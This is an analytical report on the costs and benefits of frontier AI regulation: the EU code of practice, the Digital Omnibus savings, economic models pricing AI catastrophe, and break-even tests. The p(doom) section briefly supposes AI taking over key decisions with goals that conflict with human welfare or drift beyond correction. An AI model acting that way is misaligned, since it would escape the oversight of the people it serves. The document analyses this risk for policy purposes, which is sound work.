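The AI Act leaves open how developers should meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts therefore wrote a code of practice, with comments from more than 1,000 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

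The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and contains the most expensive tasks.

| Task | What the developer does | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Write scenarios for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and any other systemic risk it identifies | Specialists' time |
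| Evaluations | Run standard tests, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and study how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks | Staff, volunteers and computing power |
| Security | Protect the model's weights from theft | Security staff and equipment |
| Outside review | Give independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions | Evaluators' fees and support staff |
| Incident reporting | Track serious incidents after release and report them | Continuous monitoring |

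Developers must repeat the risk assessment before releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. They can skip the outside review if the model is about as safe as one that already complies. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expect most new models to need this review because companies want each release to differ from the last.

The table omits what may be the largest expense. Developers must set limits on acceptable risk in advance and may release a model only if every systemic risk is within those limits. If a model exceeds a limit, the developer has to add safeguards and test again, and loses sales in the meantime.

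### Updating the outside cost estimate

Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, suggested in a 2024 report that when lawmakers amend a proposal, officials quickly update the original assessment and make their guesses explicit. Nobody published such an update for the general-purpose AI duties, but The Future Society's 2023 calculation provides most of the inputs for a rough one.

That calculation assumed five additional staff: three operations and legal staff earning €200,000 a year, and two researchers earning €424,906, the highest salary the group found advertised. They would work for three months on a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, and a third longer for each tenfold increase in operations.

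The Future Society's estimate for the outside review included ten expert days a month at $3,000 a day, €30,000 in other fees, and the time of one and a half of the developer's own staff. It assumed that most reviews would last one month and those of the largest models three. It also factored in the chance that a model would fail and need a second review, which rose from 10% for the smallest models to 90% for the largest. It based its flat €360,000 estimate for documents and quality management on the 2021 figures for an ordinary high-risk product.

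Two assumptions need updating. First, the total investment includes reusable chips, so training cost is a better comparison. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at the 10²⁵ threshold costs tens of millions of euros. The table uses €50 million for such a model and €500 million for one ten times larger. Second, the final code names four risks that every developer must assess, so the last two columns assume a separate team and a separate outside review for each risk.

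| Training operations | The Future Society's cost | Share of total investment | Share of training cost | Cost with four teams and reviews | Share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | €0.98 million | 0.42% | 2.0% | €2.8 million | 5.7% |
| 10²⁶ | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.3% | €4.6 million | 0.9% |

On these assumptions, a leading developer could afford the staff and reviews even if they cost several times as much. They are a larger financial burden for a company whose model only just exceeds the threshold. For that company, the share of training cost in the last column is close to the 4–5% of development cost that the Commission estimated for high-risk systems in 2021.

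Applying this range to the 33 models of July 2025 gives a total of about €30–150 million, spread over the years in which developers released them. This total leaves out security, incident monitoring and delayed releases. The Future Society's estimate also left out security, which Parliament's text required. Protecting a model's weights from a determined thief could easily cost more than employing five extra people, so the €30–150 million total is probably too low.

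### What signing the code saves

The European Commission promises companies that sign the code "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". This is plausible, because officials will check whether a signatory follows the code instead of examining a compliance method the company devised itself. But the reduction is relative to meeting the same duties in another way. If a developer would spend €3 million by following the code and €5 million otherwise, signing saves it €2 million, but the law still costs it €3 million. The Commission gave no figure for the cost of complying either way.

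The law's additional cost also depends on what developers would do without it. Soder and Prović note that the safety chapter resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, though it is more specific. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter much more rigorous than the best current practice. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. Both could be right, because practice varies between companies.

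Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, criticised the code's first draft in November 2024. They warned that one passage on training data could require from a few paragraphs to hundreds of pages, a serious uncertainty for a small firm. They also found the list of systemic risks too broad, and suggested adding new risks only if the harm would be extreme, for example equivalent to more than $10 billion in damage. The final code has a shorter list of compulsory risks but sets no such threshold.

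Meta refused to sign the final version of the code, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral supported it. Civil society groups complained that it conceded too much to industry. Torchio and Goodger object that developers don't have to give regulators a full report until they release a model, which may be too late to prevent some of the harm. This objection concerns the code's benefits and is as hard to weigh as the complaints about burden, because none of these critics estimated the code's costs or its effect on risk.

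### Risk estimates for each model but not for the law

The code requires each developer to do some of the analysis that is missing for the law as a whole. For every systemic risk it identifies, the developer must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, then compare the result with limits it has set itself. It must explain in a report to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

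These reports could greatly improve the evidence available to officials, but adding them up would not give the law's benefit, because developers have to report only the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a developer estimates that its model, with safeguards, has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year. The law prevents none of those deaths if the developer would have released the model with the same safeguards anyway, but it saves ten expected lives a year if the chance would otherwise have been two in 10,000.

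The estimates may also be hard to express in money, because developers must base their risk limits on what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. They can set such a limit without estimating deaths. Outsiders will see little of the reasoning, because developers have to publish summaries only in limited circumstances. No public document puts a monetary value on the severe risks that the general-purpose duties are meant to reduce.

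### What the Digital Omnibus counted

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that included a delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. It left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. Commission staff estimated that the AI amendments would save €297–433 million a year.

| Change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
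| Stop requiring companies to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay high-risk duties until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Simplify documents for more mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × 25% of €8,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop registering systems exempted from the high-risk category | 1,485 companies × 2.5 hours × €40 | €0.15 million |
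| Supervise more AI systems at EU level | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |

The first and third rows add up to €225 million, which matches the saving the Commission announced for small and mid-sized companies. Almost all of it therefore comes from the duty on staff knowledge, and very little from simpler documents. The 2021 assessment did not include that duty, which is how the announced saving could exceed the assessment's entire estimate for documentation.

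The average cost of €1,000 per company is a guess. In a survey of companies preparing for the AI Act, 36% of those answering put the yearly cost of the duty to train staff at up to €10,000. Commission staff chose a much lower average because large firms were overrepresented in the survey and many companies train their employees anyway. If the true average were €500, the whole package would save €111 million less.

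The 34% in the second row is the average rise in compliance costs that the same survey's 44 respondents expected if standards were not ready. But 40% of them gave no figure, and the average appears to count them as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to €113–340 million. However, companies save this money only while standards are missing, so it should not appear as a permanent yearly saving.

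The third row has a smaller mistake. Staff started with 38,000 mid-sized companies and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and 10% of those developers are affected. That gives about 520 companies, not 1,250. Correcting this lowers the saving by €1.5 million.

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected this reasoning, citing the package's far-reaching consequences. Some national governments also objected to the lack of assessments for the Commission's simplification packages, which often included new policy. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided.

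The criticism of one-sidedness is fair, since the table of savings has no column for lost protection. Staff accepted that the delay could postpone the benefits for fundamental rights, but called this proportionate without estimating the harm. They expected no change in safety because the amendments would leave the requirements intact, but the requirements cannot prevent accidents until they apply.

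The high-risk duties for AI used as a safety component in products are delayed by one year. If those duties would have prevented ten deaths a year, the delay would result in ten more deaths. Valued at €10 million per life, that loss is €100 million, which is within the €68–204 million range estimated for the savings from delaying all high-risk duties. The delay could therefore produce either a net gain or a net loss.

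Commission staff had a serious argument for waiting. They warned that without standards the duties might be unworkable or extremely expensive, in which case applying them on time would have prevented less harm. In its proposal for the AI part of the package, which became law, the Commission justified the delay by a burden "heavier than expected". Yet staff had written that no reliable calculations of the AI Act's compliance costs existed, and they based the saving from the delay on the 2021 estimates. They had no estimate of how many accidents the duties would prevent, with or without standards.

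## Economic models that put a price on AI catastrophe

Neither the European Commission nor US officials put a value on making an AI catastrophe less likely. A few economists and philosophers have tried, using the same monetary value of a life that agencies already use for road safety and air pollution. Their estimates of how much a country should spend range from nothing to almost 30% of its annual output. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about the chance of a disaster and how far spending can reduce it, neither of which anyone can measure well.

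### From one life to a whole population

All of these calculations start from the same multiplication:

Value = cut in each person's risk of death × people exposed × value of a statistical life

A programme that cut the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000 would save 33,000 expected lives among 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth $330 billion to the United States.

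In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to one person. US GDP per head is about $85,000 a year, so an average American would give up more than a year's output to avoid the risk. The amount can exceed a year's output because the $10 million covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the payment would be $5,000–10,000 a year, or 6–12% of GDP per head.

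The $100,000 is the most that people would pay to remove the risk completely. The amount they should spend depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

Jones used Covid-19 to show that people make sacrifices on this scale. The disease killed about 0.3% of Americans, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues assumed a death rate of 0.44% and calculated that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

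The comparison is suggestive, but Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody can say whether 4% was the right amount. The incentives also differ, because people who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk of infection, while someone who pays $5,000 towards AI safety hardly changes their own risk unless millions of others pay too. Behaviour during Covid-19 is therefore weak evidence of what voters would accept for AI.

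### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. There is a single danger of extinction, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. The person chooses x to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts that value to the present. The best choice is the point at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a simpler formula:

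s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here, s is the share of income spent on safety, and η is the effectiveness of that spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life, v, is about 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000 per person). With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low estimate, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

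For more exact results, Jones needed to specify how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The starting risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly spending by N people removes that share. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones then varied one assumption at a time.

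| Assumption | Best yearly spending, % of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
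| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |

A more distant danger lowers the best yearly amount because people have more years in which to spend. More effective spending can raise the best amount by giving people more reason to spend, or lower it because a smaller sum is enough. When Jones cut the starting risk to 0.1%, or reduced either the share of risk that spending could remove or the effect of spending by a factor of five, the best amount fell to zero.

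Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including starting risks from 0% to 2%. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reported Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

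### Why the baseline figure is too high

The 15.8% figure conflicts with the value of life that Jones started from. Spending that share for ten years would cost each person 1.58 years of GDP per person, or about $134,000. The risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The cost is still $88,000 if a year's income is $56,000, the consumption figure Jones used to calibrate the value of life. Jones also calculates that people would pay at most 60% of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, yet in his solution they pay 158% to remove two-thirds of it.

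The cause is probably that the equation counts benefits and costs over different periods. It includes ten years of safety spending's effect on the risk but subtracts only one year of lost consumption, the same unit it uses for the value of life. Counting all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive. In the ten-year version, this changes the answer as much as dividing the risk by ten would, so the 8.3% that Jones found for a risk of 0.5% becomes the answer for a risk of 5%. The table applies his equation to the two higher risks, which he did not tabulate.

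| Chance of extinction over the decade | Jones's equation, % of GDP a year | Counting ten years of lost consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3 | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2 | 0 |
| 5% | 33 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 40 | 15.8 |

With this correction, spending is worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The random runs have the same problem, so their 8.1% average is too high as well.

The zeros depend on Jones's assumption that even the first dollars achieve little, since halving the removable risk takes a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion. The best safety research might reduce risk far more per dollar than that, so the zeros do not show that a society facing a 1% risk should do nothing. In slides from August 2025, Jones called $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify", and this claim can be defended without the model. Ten years at that rate would cost $1 trillion, which is worth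 paying if it saves 100,000 expected American lives, as it would by cutting the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. Judging whether $1 trillion can achieve that reduction requires evidence about AI research, which the equation does not provide.

### A $400 billion package under ordinary rules

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if it follows its usual cost-benefit rules and ignores future generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. On these figures, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe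 within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures and assume that it would cut the ten-year risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, well above the cost of $400 billion.

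Most of these choices make the package look less worthwhile. If it cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, and officials used the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. But it would also be reasonable to value years of life instead of lives, as health economists often do. At $100,000 a year, the original benefit falls to $412 billion, barely more than the cost.

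Shulman and Thornley give little evidence for their assumption of 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This illustrates the number but doesn't support it. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.004 points, less than a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for the same money. Their estimate covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, which could explain some of the gap.

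Very little of the package concerns AI at all.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that checks water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |
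| Total, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion | $319.6 billion |

The pandemic measures, at about $30 billion a year, can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe occur about once a century. Cutting their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. AI has no comparable record, so the case for its share of the package rests entirely on judgement. But that share is far smaller, and on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI safety pays for itself if it cuts the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

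The package as a whole could also pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail. If half the money produced nearly all the safety, a government following cost-benefit rules would fund that half and drop the rest. Shulman and Thornley accept that one measure can reduce the benefit of another. For example, a monitoring network has fewer pathogens to catch if safer laboratories release fewer. Each part would need its own estimate, and they provide none for AI.

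### The same package in a smaller, poorer country

A government that counts only its own citizens calculates a smaller benefit from preventing a global disaster if it has fewer of them. If a country had a fifth of the US population and valued each life at a fifth of the US figure, its calculated benefit would be one twenty-fifth of the US benefit, even though the package would cost the same and protect the country equally well.

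| Assumptions | Benefit to the United States | Benefit to the smaller country | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | $646 billion | $26 billion | $400 billion |
| Less cautious | $8 trillion | $322 billion | $400 billion |

Shulman and Thornley could reply that the cautious version understates the benefits everywhere because it also ignores smaller catastrophes. Counting those would narrow the gap, but the package would still fail in the last row. A stronger reply is that countries can share the cost. If the smaller country and the United States split the $400 billion in proportion to their benefits under the cautious version, the smaller country would pay about $15 billion for protection worth $26 billion. A larger coalition could afford measures too expensive even for the United States alone.

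Such a coalition is in everyone's interest but hard to hold together. The smaller country gets its $26 billion of protection even if it pays nothing, as long as the United States goes ahead, which on these figures it would. A treaty would therefore need some way to make members pay. Alternatively, governments could count deaths abroad. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration included harm to foreigners in its estimate of the damage from carbon emissions.

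### What forecasters' probabilities do to the results

Jones assumed a 1% risk, and Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimates. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is another source of estimates. In 2022, more than 200 people, including specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events), spent four months forecasting catastrophes. The two groups disagreed widely about AI.

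| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people to die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Humanity to fall below 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | Specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

An online post, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' forecasts, using $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate. It finds that cutting the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by one-hundredth, from 0.73% to about 0.72%, would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States. The post's workings were unchecked, but a rough recalculation gives almost the same result. The figure is a lower bound because it assumes that a catastrophe kills only 10% of people. If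 the chance of catastrophe were 5%, as the specialists estimated, the same proportional cut would be worth about $58 billion.

The choice of forecasters matters even more in Jones's model. His published estimate of optimal spending to reduce AI risk is 10.2% of GDP a year with a 20-year horizon and a 1% risk, which is close to the specialists' figure for extinction by 2050. The estimate falls to zero with the superforecasters' 0.03%. Their forecasts also limit how much policy could reduce the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was only 0.01%, no AI safety programme could have cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

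These forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Newer estimates are mostly higher than the superforecasters' and no closer to agreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, of which AI contributed about 3 percentage points. The AI share is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38% and equal to the specialists' 2022 estimate. Using it would raise the value of a one-hundredth cut in the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 from $10.5 billion to about $83 billion. The Metaculus forecast may still be too optimistic, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival would not be alive to be penalized.

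In a large survey of AI researchers published in 2024, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Individual experts have given figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). To make such numbers easier to compare, Growiec and Prettner split them into steps:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

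The formula combines the probabilities that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), and that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃) or drift into conflict later and cannot be corrected (p₄). Setting each probability at 50% gives a 19% chance of catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner chose values for the four probabilities to match each expert's published total, so the formula shows where people might disagree but not who is right.

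The results also depend on when the risk is expected to occur. A 3% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 0.4% a decade, less than half of Jones's baseline. If most of the risk falls in the next ten years, the figure for this decade could be several times higher. Jones's March 2025 draft described experts as worried about "the next decade", while the published abstract refers to the next decade or two. In a model with a single moment of danger, that change alone can shift the optimal annual spending by several percent of GDP.

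### Whether a price for small risks fits a shared disaster

Agencies estimate the value of a life partly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, where the added risk is often around one in 10,000 a year. Jones applied the result to a 1% risk, which is 100 times as large. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, and each further $1,000 means giving up something more important. Jones's model accounts for this by making each dollar of lost consumption matter more as spending rises, but the simple $100,000 calculation does not. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is easier to defend because they value a change of 5.5 in 10,000, much closer to the risks workers take.

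There are also arguments for giving deaths in a single disaster more weight than the same number of separate deaths. US and British agencies have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is usually more unpleasant. Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Doom* that families and societies continue after individual deaths because people have children. Extinction is different because having children cannot insure against the death of everyone.

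Yet the same paper finds that a higher risk of extinction makes people less willing to invest in preventing it, because future benefits are worth less if no one may be alive to receive them. Suppose people discount future benefits by 2% a year, then learn of an additional 1% yearly chance of extinction and discount by 3% instead. A benefit 30 years away would lose about a quarter of its present value. This may help explain why countries spend so little on such risks, but it is a poor reason to keep spending so little, because a programme that removed the extra 1% risk would also remove the reason for the higher discount rate.

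### Counting people who are not yet born

Jones's baseline gives no weight to future generations. When he added one future generation the size of the present population and valued each newborn's life at twice that of an average living American, optimal spending in his published model rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

That allowance is small compared with counting everyone who might ever live. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a time horizon on the scale of a million years and a baseline discount rate of zero to value halving all human-made catastrophic risks. Over such a long period, even tiny reductions in risk are enormously valuable. If humanity stays at 8 billion people who each live 80 years, 100 trillion people will be born over the next million years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 100,000 expected lives,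 worth $1 trillion at $10 million each.

Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy because, followed consistently, it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept those sacrifices. They prefer to count what people alive today would willingly pay for the sake of the future. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

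The main case for the package does not depend on counting future people. About 80% of the years of American life it saves would go to people already alive. Their share of the cautious estimate of the benefit is $517 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion cost. The long-term future matters much more for an expensive measure whose benefits to people alive today do not cover its cost. The result then depends almost entirely on a moral choice that market data cannot settle.

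### What slower AI would cost

Jones's spending model takes AI progress as given. In the model, spending on safety reduces consumption but doesn't delay benefits such as new medicines or more productive factories. This assumption suits decisions about a research budget, but a law that holds back the release of an AI system could deprive people of some of those benefits.

In earlier work summarised in his 2025 slides, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Growiec and Prettner asked a similar question about growth of 30%, compared with 1.75% without an AI takeover. The answers depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction.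 Above 1, satisfaction approaches a ceiling, so no amount of wealth can make up for a substantial risk of losing everything.

| Risk aversion | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | – | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 2% or less | – | About 0.001% |
| 3 | 2% or less | 25% | – |

The last column uses a discount rate of 3%. Growiec and Prettner's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. They consider values above 1 more realistic, so by their account almost no risk of extinction is worth taking for growth.

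People would accept a much higher risk from AI if it also lengthened their lives. Jones finds that if AI could halve the death rate by curing cancer and heart disease, even very cautious people would accept a 25% risk of extinction. To someone who cares only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI, so only the total risk of death matters. Growiec and Prettner leave out the benefit of longer lives, which makes their tolerated risks too low if AI does extend lives.

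The same reasoning can be used to estimate the harm from delay. Shulman and Thornley project that about 6.45% of living Americans will die of ordinary causes over a decade, or roughly 0.65% a year. If a safety rule postponed AI that would halve that rate, each year of delay would lead to extra deaths equal to about 0.3% of the population. The rule would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points to save as many people. This estimate overstates the harm from delay, because most of those who die are old and have fewer years left, and because a new treatment takes years to reach patients however quickly AI discovers it.

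Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives another reason to expect the benefits to come slowly. Production is like a chain with many links, and growth cannot accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of them. A drug that AI designs in a week must still go through clinical trials and manufacturing. Harm may require breaking only one link, such as by hacking a financial system or misusing a virology laboratory. If dangerous abilities arrive years before most of the economic gains, a short delay to the most capable models would cost less than these growth models imply.

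## Break-even tests for frontier AI rules

Anyone who puts a price on AI catastrophe has to assume how much a law would reduce the risk. In a break-even test, the analyst instead calculates how large the reduction must be for the law's benefits to equal its costs. Decision-makers then judge whether the law could achieve that reduction.

Required cut in probability = cost of the rule ÷ value of the loss avoided

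Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year. If it targets a disaster that would cause $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for property damage, it must lower the yearly chance of that disaster by one percentage point to break even, for example from 3% to 2%. If the disaster would instead kill 1.3 million people, and officials value each death at $10 million, the loss is $13 trillion. The rule then has to lower the yearly chance by only one in 1.3 million.

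| Yearly cost of the rule | Required cut: $1 billion in damage | Required cut: 10,000 deaths | Required cut: 1.3 million deaths | Required cut: 330 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 330 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 33 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 3.3 million |

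A rule that costs $1 billion a year to prevent a disaster that does $1 billion of damage breaks even only if the disaster would otherwise happen every year. For disasters measured in deaths, the calculation values a life at $10 million, so a rule that costs $10 million a year breaks even if it saves one life a year in expectation.

SB 53 probably costs about $13.7 million a year. California's agencies asked for roughly $2.7 million a year to carry out their safety duties under the law after the first year, and the other $11 million assumes that five large developers each spend $2.2 million a year on staff. To break even at that cost, the law would have to save about 1.4 expected lives a year. Lawyers' fees and delayed products would raise both figures.

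The test is standard in UK government appraisal. The official guide, the *Green Book* (2026), tells officials to calculate "switching values", the points at which a change in a key assumption would stop an option from being value for money.

### What the UK's options would have to achieve

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published a full cost-benefit appraisal, *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), with the UK's 2023 white paper on AI. Officials preferred to have existing regulators take account of shared principles, with some central support, at an estimated net cost of £351.1 million over ten years. They estimated that a new central regulator with powers modelled on the EU's AI Act would cost £7,510.1 million. They expected both options to reduce harm from AI but put no monetary value on the reduction.

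British appraisals put a monetary value on safety using the "value of a prevented fatality", a version of the value of a statistical life. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, gives a similar figure of £2,264,000 for each fatal injury, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. At a round £2 million each, the lives of Britain's 67 million residents come to £134 trillion.

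| | Preferred option | Central regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Required cut in the chance of extinction over ten years | 2.6 in a million | 56 in a million |
| The same cut in expected British lives | 176 | 3,755 |
| Net cost per resident over ten years | £5.24 | £112 |

These figures are only illustrations, because officials designed both options to address damage to physical and mental health, discrimination and loss of privacy, not extinction. The preferred option placed no new mandatory obligations on businesses. The central regulator's requirements followed the EU's draft of April 2021, which contained no duties for general-purpose models. The cost estimate for the central regulator also assumes that about 173,000 firms that only use AI would have to act, whereas a frontier rule might apply to a dozen developers.

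The expected-lives figures are more useful than the extinction figures for judging these two options. The preferred option would break even if it prevented 18 ordinary deaths a year, for instance from medical software errors, even if it had no effect on extinction.

The calculation also mixes price years, with the net costs in 2019 prices and HSE's value in 2025 prices. If prices rose by 25% in between, the preferred option would cost £439 million in 2025 prices, and with HSE's exact value it would need a cut of 2.9 in a million, not much more than before. Discounting has a larger effect. Officials discounted the costs to 2020 at 3.5% a year, but the table treats the avoided deaths as immediate. If the disaster came at the end of the ten years, discounting the deaths at the same rate would raise the required cuts to 3.7 and 79 in a million.

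The value assigned to a life matters more than either. The London Economic reported on an academic study that rejected the £1.8 million used by UK departments and proposed £8.59 million. At the higher value, the required cuts fall to 0.6 and 13 in a million.

Officials choosing between the options should also test whether the more expensive one justifies its extra cost. The central regulator costs £7,159 million more than the preferred option, so to break even on that difference it would have to cut the risk by a further 53 in a million. It could break even compared with doing nothing and still be a poor choice if the cheaper option achieved most of the same reduction.

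### Comparing the required cut with the risk

A rule cannot remove more risk than exists. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of near-extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, and specialists put it at 1.1%. Spread evenly over the 28 years, these forecasts come to about 107 and 3,900 in a million per decade.

| Share of the risk the option would have to remove | Superforecasters | Specialists |
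|---|---|---|
| Preferred option | 2.4% | 0.07% |
| Central regulator | 52% | 1.4% |

On the superforecasters' figures, the central regulator would have to remove about half of the global extinction risk to break even. A British regulator could hardly do that, because most leading developers are in the United States and China. On the specialists' figures, it would have to remove 1.4%, which is demanding but not absurd, especially if other countries copied the British rules. If the risk today were higher, every share in the table would be smaller.

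The preferred option gave frontier developers no new duties, so it is hard to say how it would have achieved even the 0.07% reduction.

### Rules that achieve less than they need to

The break-even formula includes the cost of a rule and the size of a disaster, but not how the rule works. A law unrelated to safety would need the same cut in risk to break even as a law on safety testing that cost the same, so a low threshold is no evidence that a rule will reach it.

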